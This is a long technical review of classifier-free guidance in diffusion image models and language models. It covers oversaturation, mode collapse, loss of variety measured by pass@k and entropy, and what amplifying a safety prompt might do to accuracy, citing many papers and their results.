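Guiding a whole chain of thought doesn't always make the answers worse. Luo and Chen use a contrast to stop reasoning models from rechecking answers they have already found. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the large model's reasoning under two prompts, one asking for brevity and one asking it to double-check everything. The software adds the difference to the large model's logits at every step of the chain:

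z = z_plain + α(z_brief − z_thorough)

Here z_plain comes from the large model when it is given neither request. The formula uses three predictions instead of the two in ordinary guidance, so α doesn't convert exactly to γ.

At α = 5, Qwen3-32B used 31% fewer thinking tokens than without the contrast across 528 problems in mathematics, science and programming. Its accuracy fell by 0.9 points from 70.8%, a difference Luo and Chen treat as no change. They also ran a version closer to guided decoding, in which Qwen3-32B supplied the contrast itself at α = 1. On AIME 2025, the model used 26% fewer tokens in this version and scored 73.3%, compared with 72.2% without the contrast.

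Several features of the method probably protect accuracy. The software discards tokens that are improbable under the large model, much as a plausibility threshold does, and it doesn't steer the final answer. The two prompts also usually produce similar predictions while the model is still working towards an answer. On AIME 2025, their predictions differed about seven times as much after the correct answer had first appeared as before it, so most of the steering came after that point.

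The protection has limits. Raising α from 5 to 10 lowered the AIME 2025 score by 7.8 points. Keeping α at 5 but taking the contrast from a 1.7-billion-parameter model shortened the reasoning chains by 58% and lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 50.0%.

### What a safety prompt might do

Of these researchers, only Zhong and colleagues tested general ability with a real safety prompt, which they contrasted with their opposite prompt. They used MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Alpaca-7B's score went from 47.7 to 47.9 and Vicuna-7B's from 43.8 to 43.9. This is good evidence that guidance did not harm these models' knowledge, but a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so the test doesn't show whether mistakes would build up over a long chain of reasoning.

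No published experiment seems to have measured how amplifying a safety prompt affects a reasoning model's accuracy. *SafeMath* (2026) comes fairly close. It used mathematics models and word problems that contain unsafe material, and reports that steering the models towards safety also made them more accurate. But the method doesn't contrast two prompts, so the result shows only that safety and mathematical accuracy can improve together.

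Luo and Chen's findings suggest that the damage will depend on the subject. On an ordinary algebra problem, a safety prompt and a default prompt should lead to nearly the same predictions at each step, so guidance would have little difference to amplify. But if a pharmacist asks about a dangerous combination of drugs, the safety prompt could change predictions throughout the reasoning by adding warnings or steering the model away from specific quantities. Guidance would then have the strongest effect on the steps that the answer depends on. A test that used only mathematics benchmarks could miss this damage.

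## What does strong guidance do to image models?

Strong guidance gives images garish colours and artifacts, which is called oversaturation. It also makes images of the same subject more alike, and they can end up concentrated on a few types, which is called mode collapse. A little guidance makes a set of generated images more realistic overall. Many text-to-image models use several times that amount because stronger guidance makes each image clearer and closer to its description.

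### How a diffusion model generates an image

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real images, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and teach a neural network to predict the noise. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image. To generate a new image, the software starts from pure noise, moves the image slightly towards the network's estimate and runs the network again on the cleaner result. It repeats this until no noise is left.

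The network can also receive a label or a written description. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to work both with and without a label. Blanking out the label in 10% or 20% of the training examples worked about equally well, while 50% gave worse images. At each step of generation, the software runs the network once with the label and once with the blank, then combines the two noise predictions:

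ε_γ = ε_blank + γ (ε_label − ε_blank)

This has the same form as the rule for text, with noise predictions in place of logits. A noise prediction also shows which pixel changes would make the noisy image more probable, so the difference between the two predictions shows which changes would make the image fit its label better. Guidance exaggerates those changes at every step.

*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) notes that without guidance, text-to-image models tend to produce incoherent images that don't match the prompt, for reasons that remain unclear.

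### The first measurements of the cost

Researchers usually judge generated images with two scores, both of which rely on Inception, an image-recognition network. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. Inception converts each image into a list of numbers describing its features, and the software calculates the mean m and covariance matrix C of each set:

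FID = ‖m_real − m_gen‖² + trace(C_real + C_gen − 2(C_real C_gen)^½)

A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two sets of images have the same feature means and covariances. Covariance measures how the features vary, so FID gets worse when the images lose variety as well as when they look unrealistic.

The Inception Score uses the network's guesses about what each image shows:

Inception Score = exp(average over images of D(p(class | image) ‖ p(class)))

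Here D is the KL divergence and p(class) is Inception's average prediction over all the images. A higher score is better, and the score is high when Inception classifies each image confidently and the whole set covers many classes. The score largely fails to measure variety within a class, so a model that produced the same clear image for every dog would not score lower.

Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 images at each guidance strength, using models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives results for images 64 and 128 pixels wide.

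| γ | FID, 64 px | Inception Score, 64 px | FID, 128 px | Inception Score, 128 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1.5 | 5.74 | 119.3 | 2.98 | 208.0 |
| 2 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 3 | 21.03 | 225.5 | 15.93 | 377.4 |
| 5 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

The best guidance strength depends on which score is used. FID is best at γ = 1.1 for the smaller images and 1.3 for the larger ones, while the Inception Score is still rising at γ = 5, the strongest setting tested. At γ = 2, the larger images have a slightly worse FID than with no guidance, but their Inception Score has more than tripled. Ho and Salimans also show random samples that become clearer but less varied as guidance increases. They warn that this loss of variety could do harm where the training data already underrepresents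 some groups.

Guidance with a separate classifier had been suspected of improving these scores by fooling image-recognition networks. Ho and Salimans found much the same trade-off without a classifier, so fooling those networks doesn't seem to explain it.

However, FID doesn't fully match what people see as quality, and users often set guidance far above the strength that minimises FID. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024) say in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* that models such as Stable Diffusion generally need strong guidance to produce good images that match the prompt. They tested Stable Diffusion XL at γ = 15.

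### Why the colours go wrong

One cause of oversaturation is that guidance pushes pixel values out of range. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, studied this in Imagen, Google's text-to-image model. Pixel values in its training images run from −1 to 1, but strong guidance pushes the estimate of the clean image beyond those limits. The network then takes the result as input, but it was not trained on such values, so its next estimate is less reliable. The errors can grow at each step until the image is unnatural or even blank. Clipping every estimate to the training range prevented blank images, but very strong guidance still produced oversaturated images with less detail.

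Sadat and colleagues explain what pushes the values outwards. They split the change made by guidance into a part parallel to the estimated image and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part simply multiplies the image by a number, much like turning up the contrast:

multiplier = 1 + (γ − 1) × (size of parallel part / size of image)

Suppose the parallel part is 5% of the size of the image. At γ = 2, the multiplier is 1.05, and a pixel at 0.7 moves to 0.735. At γ = 15, the multiplier is 1.7, and the same pixel moves to 1.19, which is out of range. This can happen at every step.

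In one demonstration, Sadat and colleagues applied each part of the change alone. The parallel part increased saturation and barely changed image quality, while the perpendicular part improved quality without oversaturation. A method that weakens the parallel part and makes two other changes reduced saturation in all five models they tested. So the oversaturation seems largely separable from the benefits of guidance.

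Song and Lai (2025) instead attribute oversaturation to the low-frequency part of the signal, which carries broad areas of colour and overall layout rather than fine detail (*Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*). When they removed the high-frequency part before applying guidance, the images lost detail but were still oversaturated. They then split the low-frequency part according to how much it changed from one step to the next. Removing the parts that changed least relieved the oversaturation, while removing those that changed most didn't help and sometimes ruined the image.

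Song and Lai's explanation is that small adjustments in a constant direction add up. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.5 and receives an adjustment of 0.01 at each of ten steps, which guidance multiplies by γ. It ends at 0.6 when γ = 1, at 1.0 when γ = 5 and at 2.0 when γ = 15. They argue that fluctuating adjustments correct themselves. But their example alternates between +0.3 and −0.2, which still adds 0.1 every two steps, half as fast as their constant adjustment of 0.1 per step.

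Song and Lai call the build-up a "possible" root cause. That caution seems about right, because their evidence for the mechanism is a handful of example images, and deleting part of the signal is a crude test. Their account is also compatible with the other two, since a steady push in one direction can move pixels out of the permitted range.

They also measured ordinary guidance at three strengths. The CLIP score in the table estimates how well an image matches its prompt, and higher is better.

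| Model and measure | γ = 5 | γ = 10 | γ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, saturation | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, FID | 37.5 | 37.4 | 39.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, CLIP score | 16.8 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, saturation | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, FID | 91.4 | 96.4 | 112.7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, CLIP score | 17.1 | 17.1 | 17.4 |

Tripling γ from 5 to 15 increased saturation by more than a fifth in both models but hardly changed how well the images matched their prompts. Most of the improvement in prompt matching that CLIP can measure had apparently occurred by γ = 5.

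### Guided images also miss the tilted distribution

The tilted distribution favours images that strongly suggest their label, so sampling from it would be expected to reduce variety. Image guidance does not sample from this distribution, and neither does guided decoding, but the reasons differ. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) explains the problem for combinations of diffusion models in general. Correct sampling requires the distribution obtained by tilting first and then adding noise. Guidance instead uses the one obtained by adding noise to the labelled and unlabelled distributions separately and then tilting. The two match only when there is no noise.

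Bradley and Nakkiran work out the size of the error in a case simple enough to solve exactly. Each "image" is a single number. Images with the label follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while images in general have mean 0 and variance 2. The tilted distribution then has variance 2/(γ + 1). They compare this with two standard samplers, DDPM, which adds a little fresh noise at every step, and DDIM, which adds none after the start. Their formulas for the variance of the guided samples are:

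DDPM: (2 − 2^(2−2γ)) / (2γ − 1)

DDIM: 2^(1−γ)

| γ | Tilted distribution | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

Both samplers produce less variety than the tilted distribution has, and DDIM's variance shrinks exponentially as γ grows. At large γ, the DDPM variance is about half the tilted variance. (The paper says "about twice", which contradicts its own formulas.) Without guidance, both samplers produce the same distribution, but at γ = 5 the same model could produce very different amounts of variety depending on the sampler.

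Bradley and Nakkiran also show that, when the steps are very small, DDPM guidance alternates between two kinds of step. An ordinary denoising step moves the sample towards images with the label, and a sharpening step moves it towards a tilted distribution and adds a little noise. The tilted distribution has a strength of 2γ − 1, which is 9 when γ is 5. But there is only one sharpening step at each noise level, which isn't enough to reach that strength.

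### Samples can move to the edge of a class

Guidance can change which images a model generates for a class even when the tilted distribution is the same as the class's original distribution. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, consider two classes of points that fill separate squares, one on the left and one on the right. Every point in the right-hand square is certain to belong to the right-hand class, so no point represents the class better than another, and the tilted distribution is the same at every γ. Yet guided samples crowd towards the edge of the square farthest from the other class.

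This happens because the sampler works with noisy points. Noise makes the two squares overlap, so in the early steps a point further to the right is more likely to belong to the right-hand class. Guidance exaggerates this evidence and pushes the samples outwards. Once the noise is gone, a point's position within its square no longer indicates its class, but the samples are already near the edge. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) describes the same tendency in guidance with a separate classifier, which drives samples away from regions where the classifier is uncertain.

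Chidambaram and colleagues prove the result for two classes on separate intervals of a line. They also show that under strong guidance, a sample first moves past the edge of the data and then comes back. The network has seen little data there, so its predictions are unreliable and the sample may never return. For any nonzero network error, they construct a case in which strong enough guidance leaves nearly all samples outside the data. The guidance strength needed for this grows only very slowly as the network becomes more accurate.

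They tested the idea on handwritten digits, where the images looked best to them at γ = 4, the strongest setting they tried at which samples didn't swing out and come back. For photographs, they used a separate classifier to guide an ImageNet model and saw no swing back even at a strength of 25. But pixel values began to leave the permitted range above a strength of 5, the strength at which they judged the images best. The theory of separate classes doesn't cover this case, though the result fits the explanation of oversaturation in Imagen.

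Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, study overlapping classes, each a Gaussian of the same shape. They prove that a guided sample is at least as likely to belong to its target class as the unguided sample from the same starting noise, and that this probability approaches 1 as γ grows. For this they assume that the centres of the classes lie in roughly perpendicular directions from some common point, unless there are only two classes. They also prove, without any condition on the centres, that guidance with DDIM never increases the entropy of the samples, a measure of how spread out they are.

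In their results, when three classes lie in a line and a user guides samples towards the middle one, moderate guidance draws the samples to the centre, but guidance beyond a threshold can split the class in two. The threshold depends on the sampler's step size, probably because a long step under strong guidance overshoots the centre.

### Magnified features and the image from zero noise

In the most recent theory, *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) represent the unlabelled distribution as a single Gaussian and the labelled one as a mixture of several. For the prompt "a fox", the clusters in the mixture might be foxes facing left and foxes facing right. Most earlier work treats the unlabelled distribution as a detailed mixture of all the classes, but Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues point out that real models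 generate much worse images without a label, so they probably represent images in general only roughly.

To solve the problem exactly, they assume that every cluster has the same covariance Σ as the single Gaussian and lies at the same distance from its centre, m. If cluster k has centre μ_k and makes up a share π_k of the images, the guided distribution is

p_γ(x) = W(x) × sum over clusters of π_k × N(x; m + γ(μ_k − m), γΣ)

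where N(x; a, C) is a Gaussian with centre a and covariance C. The sum describes a magnified version of the original mixture. Each cluster is γ times as far from m, so whatever distinguishes it from the average image is γ times as strong, and its variance is γ times as large.

The factor W then pulls the samples back towards one particular image:

W(x) = γ^(n/2) × exp(−r(x)² × (γ − 1)/(2γ))

Here n is the number of dimensions, and r(x) is the distance from zero, in standard deviations, of the starting noise that leads to x. W is largest for the image the sampler makes when it starts from zero noise.

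The pull comes from the sampler's starting noise. The guided steps would produce exactly the magnified mixture if that noise had variance γ. In practice it has variance 1, so samples start closer to zero and too many end up near the zero-noise image.

Pfrommer and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which each image is a single number. The labelled distribution has two equal clusters, centred on −3 and 3, each with variance 1. The unlabelled distribution is centred on 0 and also has variance 1. In one dimension, r(x)² equals γz², where z is the point on a standard bell curve that has the same share of samples below it as x has in the magnified mixture. So W = √γ × exp(−z² × (γ − 1)/2).

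At γ = 3, the magnified clusters are centred on −9 and 9, each with a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73. Take the two points one standard deviation either side of 9:

- At x = 7.27, about 58% of the magnified mixture lies below, so z = 0.20 and W = 1.66.
- At x = 10.73, about 92% lies below, so z = 1.41 and W = 0.24.

The magnified mixture gives these two points the same probability density, but the guided distribution gives the inner one about seven times the density of the outer one. The same formulas give the position of the whole upper cluster at different guidance strengths.

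| γ | Centre of magnified cluster | Median of guided samples | Middle 68% of guided samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 to 4.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.1 | 6.7 to 9.4 |
| 10 | 30 | 27.0 | 24.8 to 28.7 |
| 20 | 60 | 54.7 | 51.9 to 56.9 |

The samples end up far outside the range of the original data. Their spread also increases, from 2 to 5, but their distance from the centre increases much more, so they become more alike relative to that distance. This increase in spread differs from Wu and colleagues' finding that guidance never increases entropy, because the two theories assume different unlabelled distributions.

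In this example, each cluster keeps half of the samples because zero noise leads to 0, which is midway between the clusters. If the zero-noise image of a fox faced left, left-facing foxes would probably become more common as γ increased.

The pull towards the zero-noise image is limited, because the fraction (γ − 1)/(2γ) in the formula for W never exceeds one half, however strong the guidance. Pfrommer and colleagues' proof also shows that the guided sampler never brings samples closer together than their starting noises were, when both distances are measured in standard deviations, so the samples can't all collapse into a single image. But some clusters could still lose nearly all their samples, because the samples could stay well apart within one cluster.

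### Tests on real image models

Pfrommer and colleagues looked for these effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and their own ImageNet models. For each prompt or class, they generated 10,000 images at each guidance strength up to γ = 12, then clustered the images using the models' compressed representations of them.

As the theory predicts, stronger guidance moved each cluster along the line from the average unlabelled image to the cluster's centre, with no overall shift in random perpendicular directions. But some movement along the line was inevitable, because the researchers drew it to where the cluster's centre was at γ = 12. The shape of the clusters is better evidence, because at high γ the samples were lopsided in the way that a pull back towards the centre would cause.

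The most direct test of mode collapse used FLUX-Klein-9B and prompts whose images fall into two types, such as an animal facing left or right or a flower in one of two colours. For each prompt, the model generated images from the same 512 starting noises at every guidance strength, and a vision-language model sorted the images by type. As guidance increased, the type that matched the image generated from zero noise became more common, but some images of the other type remained even at γ = 12. The main chart overstates the typical effect because it shows only the five prompts with the largest increases among those that began fairly evenly split.

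Starting from zero noise often gave badly distorted images, because the networks were never trained on such an input. Pfrommer and colleagues instead started from noise that kept its fine grain but lacked the coarse patterns that determine an image's layout.

They also increased the variance of the starting noise to γ, which in theory should remove the pull. The resulting images had many artifacts, but their layout and style varied more than in images made from ordinary noise. This supports the idea that the mismatch at the start causes some of the sameness.

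The exact solution relies on assumptions that real models don't meet. Pfrommer and colleagues give the unlabelled distribution the same covariance as a single cluster, but acknowledge that it should be much more spread out. Their theory also depends on the model being poor at generating images without a label. They suggest that if models get better at this, guidance may become less useful and the theory may no longer apply.

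## Does it make text more uniform and exaggerated, as it does images?

Guidance usually narrows the range of words a language model is likely to choose, and strong guidance can exaggerate an instruction's effect on tone to the point of caricature. Both effects resemble those seen in images, but the evidence for them in text is much weaker. The measurements of lost variety come from small or unusual models, none of them running with a safety prompt, and most of the evidence of exaggeration consists of single samples.

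Uniform text is not a problem when an operator has forbidden something, because the operator wants a refusal every time. Lost variety matters more when users ask for stories or ideas, or when software makes many attempts at a task and keeps the best one.

### Measuring variety in text

Token entropy, the simplest measure, shows how widely the model spreads its probability at each step. It can miss similarity between whole replies, so researchers also sample several replies and compare them. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. Self-BLEU measures how much each reply's wording overlaps with the others, so a higher score means less variety.

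Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More to Solve More*, give an example of the kind of text that scores badly. They asked the model LLaDA-8B for five creative prompts for a picture of a dog. At a temperature of 0.2, all five included a blue sky in the background, even the one about a dog asleep in bed. The model wasn't using guidance, so a low temperature can produce very uniform text even without it.

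Where a computer can check the answers, pass@k gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%, and guidance changes these rates to 60% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 30%, but average pass@100 falls from 93% to 50%, because the model can no longer solve the second problem. Comparing the two scores can therefore reveal a loss of variety even when average accuracy improves.

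The same arithmetic applies to a user who keeps retrying a forbidden request. If 2% of replies break the operator's rule, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one that does. Guidance that eliminated these rare replies would make the system much safer against persistent users while barely changing its average failure rate, but nobody seems to have tested whether guidance has this effect.

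Comparisons between repeated replies need random sampling. Dong and colleagues ran every experiment at temperature zero, where a model gives essentially the same reply each time, so their results can't show whether guidance reduces variety. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026), a study of guidance in LLaDA-8B, also turns off random sampling.

### Rare solutions disappear first

The most direct evidence still comes from Sanchez and colleagues (2023), who ran Falcon-7B, a model without chat training, on 32,902 examples from a collection of language tasks. Guidance lowered the mean token entropy from 5.4 to 4.7. If these figures use natural logarithms, this is like choosing among about 110 equally likely tokens instead of about 220.

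They also compared the smallest sets of tokens that cover 90% of the probability. The guided and unguided sets had only about half their tokens in common, so guidance changed which tokens were likely as well as how many. The guided model's entropy was close to that of the chat-trained version of Falcon without guidance, so an ordinary chat model may have less variety for guidance to remove.

The team then tested CodeGen-350M, a small programming model, on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks. They amplified the task description, not a system prompt. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at three temperatures. The paper also lists results for models with 2 and 6 billion parameters, but their figures are identical, which suggests a copying error.

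| γ | pass@1, temp. 0.2 | pass@100, temp. 0.2 | pass@1, temp. 0.6 | pass@100, temp. 0.6 | pass@1, temp. 0.8 | pass@100, temp. 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 22.0 | 8.9 | 23.7 | 7.2 | 29.4 |
| 1.1 | 11.8 | 20.1 | 10.0 | 25.5 | 7.8 | 22.5 |
| 1.5 | 10.9 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 24.9 | 8.0 | 26.1 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 17.6 | 7.6 | 20.1 | 7.4 | 21.3 |

As in the two-problem example, slight guidance at a temperature of 0.2 raised pass@1 but lowered pass@100, though the fall from 22.0% to 20.1% is only three tasks. At the same temperature, γ = 2 lowered both scores, so the model was losing accuracy as well as variety. The clearest sign of lost variety is at a temperature of 0.8, where γ = 2 left pass@1 about the same but cut pass@100 by eight points, or 13 tasks.

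Mild guidance wasn't always harmful. At a temperature of 0.6, a γ of 1.1 or 1.5 improved both scores. At 0.8, the scores rose and fell by several points between neighbouring strengths, so it is unclear exactly where the harm begins.

Sanchez and colleagues found many tasks that the model solved occasionally without guidance but never with it, which supports the idea that rare solutions disappear first. They conclude that guidance makes the model follow the prompt more closely but slightly reduces "variability and creativity".

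A plausibility threshold can reduce variety too, since it sometimes leaves only one possible token, as in Yin and colleagues' cell-phone example. *Mind the Gap* (2025) notes that the original contrastive decoding, which contrasts two models, gives more varied text than other search-based methods but less varied text than nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens.

### When guidance adds variety

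Zhang and colleagues prove a simple condition for when guidance reduces entropy. Applied to the guided rule at γ = 1, it is

rate of change of entropy = −Cov(log p_instr, log p_instr − log p_ref)

The covariance is taken over tokens drawn from the instructed prediction. When the instruction mostly promotes tokens that are already likely, the covariance is positive and raising γ slightly lowers the entropy. When the instruction promotes unlikely tokens, the covariance is negative and raising γ slightly increases the entropy.

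In the earlier example where a safety prompt lowered "Sure" from 0.95 to 0.8, the covariance is −0.35, so a little guidance raises the entropy. The condition applies only to small changes in γ, so it doesn't rule out the fall in entropy under stronger guidance.

*Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey of text diffusion models, describes guidance as promoting variety. It argues that subtracting a prediction made without the prompt suppresses generic replies that would suit any prompt. This is compatible with the HumanEval results, because replies to different prompts can become more distinct while repeated replies to one prompt become more alike.

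For an operator, the effect may depend on what guidance amplifies. Amplifying the user's message should make replies to different users differ more. Amplifying a system prompt exaggerates something every conversation shares, so it could also make those replies more alike.

To make the output more diverse, *G2* (2025) contrasts a model's prediction under the original prompt with its predictions under prompts designed to encourage variety and avoid duplicates. So contrasting prompts doesn't in itself reduce variety.

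### Exaggerated tone

The closest thing in text to an image's garish colour is a style that overdoes something the prompt asked for, as in the over-enthusiastic chatbot ("Oh my goodness!") and the childlike fairy tale about a unicorn.

Guidance also pushes the model to repeat words from the prompt. Sanchez and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France" and listed the tokens that the contrast favoured most at each step. After the model had described the dragon flying over the Eiffel Tower, the top five were all variants of "dragon" with different capitals or endings. But the continuation shown referred to the dragon only as "it". A high contrast score isn't enough to get a very unlikely token chosen, but stronger guidance would give that score more weight.

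Dong and colleagues ran one of the few numerical tests of style. They told five models to write like people aged 6, 12, 18 or 25, then compared the school grade level of the text with the target. Without guidance, the average gap was 2.7 grades, because the models tended to use language that was too advanced. Guidance narrowed the gap to 2.2 grades at γ = 2 and 2.1 at γ = 3.

In this test, guidance therefore brought the style closer to what the prompt asked for. The models had been under-following the instruction, so there was room to strengthen it before the text became exaggerated. There is less room when a model already follows an instruction well. The test also averages the size of the gap across the ages, so it could hide overshooting at some of them.

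Exaggeration may partly limit itself in text, because both runs of the model are conditioned on the same reply. Once the reply has opened with "Oh my goodness!", the run with the default prompt should also give an enthusiastic continuation a higher probability. The two predictions then differ less, so guidance has less of a difference to amplify.

### Text models that work like image models

Some text models generate by diffusion, which makes them useful for comparing text with images. Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, trained one to paraphrase questions from the website Quora. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and removes noise from the embeddings as an image model removes noise from pixels. It then replaces each embedding with the nearest real token. Buzzard blanked out the input in 10%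 of the training examples, as is done when training image models.

This model behaved much like an image generator. Raising γ above 1 improved the paraphrases but made them more alike, and too much guidance lowered their quality. At γ = 2.5, the embeddings were still relatively far from any real token near the end of the process, whereas unguided ones had settled close to real tokens. This closely resembles pixels leaving their permitted range in images. Buzzard's explanation is that the predictions with and without the input eventually approach the same token, so the remaining difference is mostly error, which guidance amplifies.

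Masked diffusion models are closer to ordinary language models because they work with whole tokens. The reply starts as a row of blanks, called masks. At each step, the model predicts every missing token and the software fills in some of them, in any order, until no masks remain. In the standard version, which LLaDA-8B uses, filled-in tokens stay fixed.

He, Rojas and Tao (2025), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, solve the guided process exactly for texts of one or two tokens, assuming perfect predictions. They treat the reference distribution as a mixture of several classes of text. For a single token x, guidance towards one class gives

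p_γ(x) is proportional to p(x | class) × p(class | x)^(γ − 1)

If a token belongs to no other class, the last factor is 1. If half of its occurrences belong to other classes, guidance halves its weight at γ = 2 and cuts it to a sixteenth at γ = 5. Guidance towards pirate speech, for example, would remove ordinary words and keep distinctive pirate words in their original proportions. This would make the text both more exaggerated and less varied.

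With two tokens, the samples no longer follow the tilted distribution. We can apply the formula from He and colleagues to the earlier two-token example at γ = 2.

| Reply | Tilted distribution | Left to right | Masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.575 |
| A D | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| B C | 0.189 | 0.25 | 0.223 |
| B D | 0.189 | 0.25 | 0.196 |

Unlike a left-to-right model, a masked model sometimes fills in the second position first. The instruction favours C there, and C makes A more likely, so the masked model chooses A 58% of the time, compared with 50% for the left-to-right model and 62% under the tilted distribution. In this example, the order of writing changes how much variety guidance removes.

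Masked models also have a problem that left-to-right models avoid. Rojas, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion*, show that in some versions of the method, the normaliser Z speeds up the filling of masks. For a single token under a common schedule, the chance that it is still masked is

(fraction of time remaining)^Z

Halfway through, this is 50% without guidance but only 32% when Z = 1.64. The sampler then fills in too much at once, which makes its approximation less accurate. Dividing by Z removes the effect, and this correction improved LLaDA-8B's mathematics scores at every guidance strength that Rojas and colleagues tested. Some of the damage in masked models therefore comes from a fault in the sampler and is not evidence about ordinary chat models, which always write one token at a time.

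Tests of how varied LLaDA-8B's outputs are give mixed results. Zhang and colleagues compared the model with and without guidance on two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP.

| Test | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 32.9 | 33.7 |
| HumanEval, pass@32 | 41.1 | 41.2 |
| MBPP, pass@1 | 40.2 | 37.3 |
| MBPP, pass@32 | 48.2 | 45.9 |

Guidance changed almost nothing on HumanEval. On MBPP, both scores fell by similar amounts, which looks more like lost accuracy than lost variety. The researchers tuned the guidance strength for the comparison, so a poorly chosen strength could do more harm. A separate method that pushes the model to explore raised its HumanEval pass@32 to 55.8, so the unguided model also had little variety to lose.

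### Early choices and late ones

*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) predicts that strong guidance during image generation reduces variety in the overall image when applied early and in the details when applied late. In one example, repeated pictures of a futuristic city had nearly identical flying cars when guidance was strongest at the end.

Findings from masked models seem at first to conflict on when guidance helps. Rojas and colleagues find that strong early guidance harms the output and later guidance helps. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, find that most of the benefit of guidance comes early. They tested LLaDA at γ = 3 on 13 kinds of writing constraint, such as using certain keywords or expressing a certain sentiment, with 200 prompts for each. For every prompt, they looked for the earliest point at which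 they could turn guidance off without a meaningful loss of success. On the keyword, length and sentiment tasks, typically more than half of the text was still masked at that point.

Rojas and colleagues tested the timing of guidance on images using FID, a score that worsens when the images lose variety, while Zhou and colleagues counted how often a text met its constraint. Early guidance may fix the kind of output the model produces, which would help it meet a constraint but reduce variety.

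Late guidance also worsened results in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Turning it off at a cutoff specific to each prompt raised success on the sentiment task from 66.6% to 70.8%. Across 905 prompts, it also lowered the text's perplexity, measured with GPT-2, from 123 to 85. Excessive guidance had apparently made the text less natural, somewhat as it does with images.

### Which image results apply to text

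The table compares guidance in standard image diffusion models with guidance in ordinary left-to-right language models.

| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | Strong colours and class-specific features | Overdone tone and pressure to repeat prompt words |
| Values out of range | Pixels can exceed the range seen in training | Every choice is still a valid token |
| Reference prediction | A specially trained blank mode, often of poor quality | The same model under another prompt, usually fluent |
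| Later correction | Each step can revise the whole image | A token is final once written |

The difference in reference predictions may help explain why image models tolerate much stronger guidance. If the blank mode makes poor images, moving away from it improves quality as well as adherence. A chat model already writes well under its default prompt, so moving away from that doesn't improve quality in the same way. *Improving Text Style Transfer using Masked Diffusion Language Models with Inference-time Scaling* (2025) describes an exception, a text model trained with its input masked out, as image models are.

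In a separate test, Buzzard made the software convert each embedding to a real token at every step instead of only at the end. Quality improved, but self-BLEU, which measures how similar outputs are to one another, rose from 59.5 to 81.8 because the model committed to particular wording earlier. Zhou and colleagues tried the reverse on failed replies from LLaDA, which, unlike ordinary chat models, can revise tokens it has already filled in. When they masked three of the filled positions again and resumed guidance, between 37% and 41% of the replies recovered, compared with 23% when they left every token in place.

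Two results about guidance in image models can also be proved for text. The first is that guidance does not sample from the tilted distribution. He and colleagues prove this for masked models, and for left-to-right models it follows from the leftover normalisers. The second is that stronger guidance makes an output more typical of its condition. For a single token with the preceding text fixed, the average of log(p_instr / p_ref) under guidance changes with γ at a rate equal to its variance, so it never falls as γ increases. This result does not extend to a whole reply.

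The link between oversaturated images and an overdone tone in text is only an analogy. The idea that guidance magnifies whatever distinguishes an instructed reply from an average one is also an analogy, based on a result that Pfrommer and colleagues prove for images in a simplified model. Their proof relies on continuous Gaussian distributions, so it doesn't apply to tokens, which are discrete.

Other results about images do not hold for text. Wu and colleagues' theorem that guidance never increases entropy is false for text, as the example with "Sure" and "Sorry" shows. Chidambaram and colleagues found that guidance pushes images towards the edge of their class even when the classes are completely separate. In He and colleagues' theory, by contrast, guidance has no effect on classes that share no tokens at any position, because masking a token never blurs it into a different one. But real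 kinds of text share most of their words, so this exception matters little in practice.

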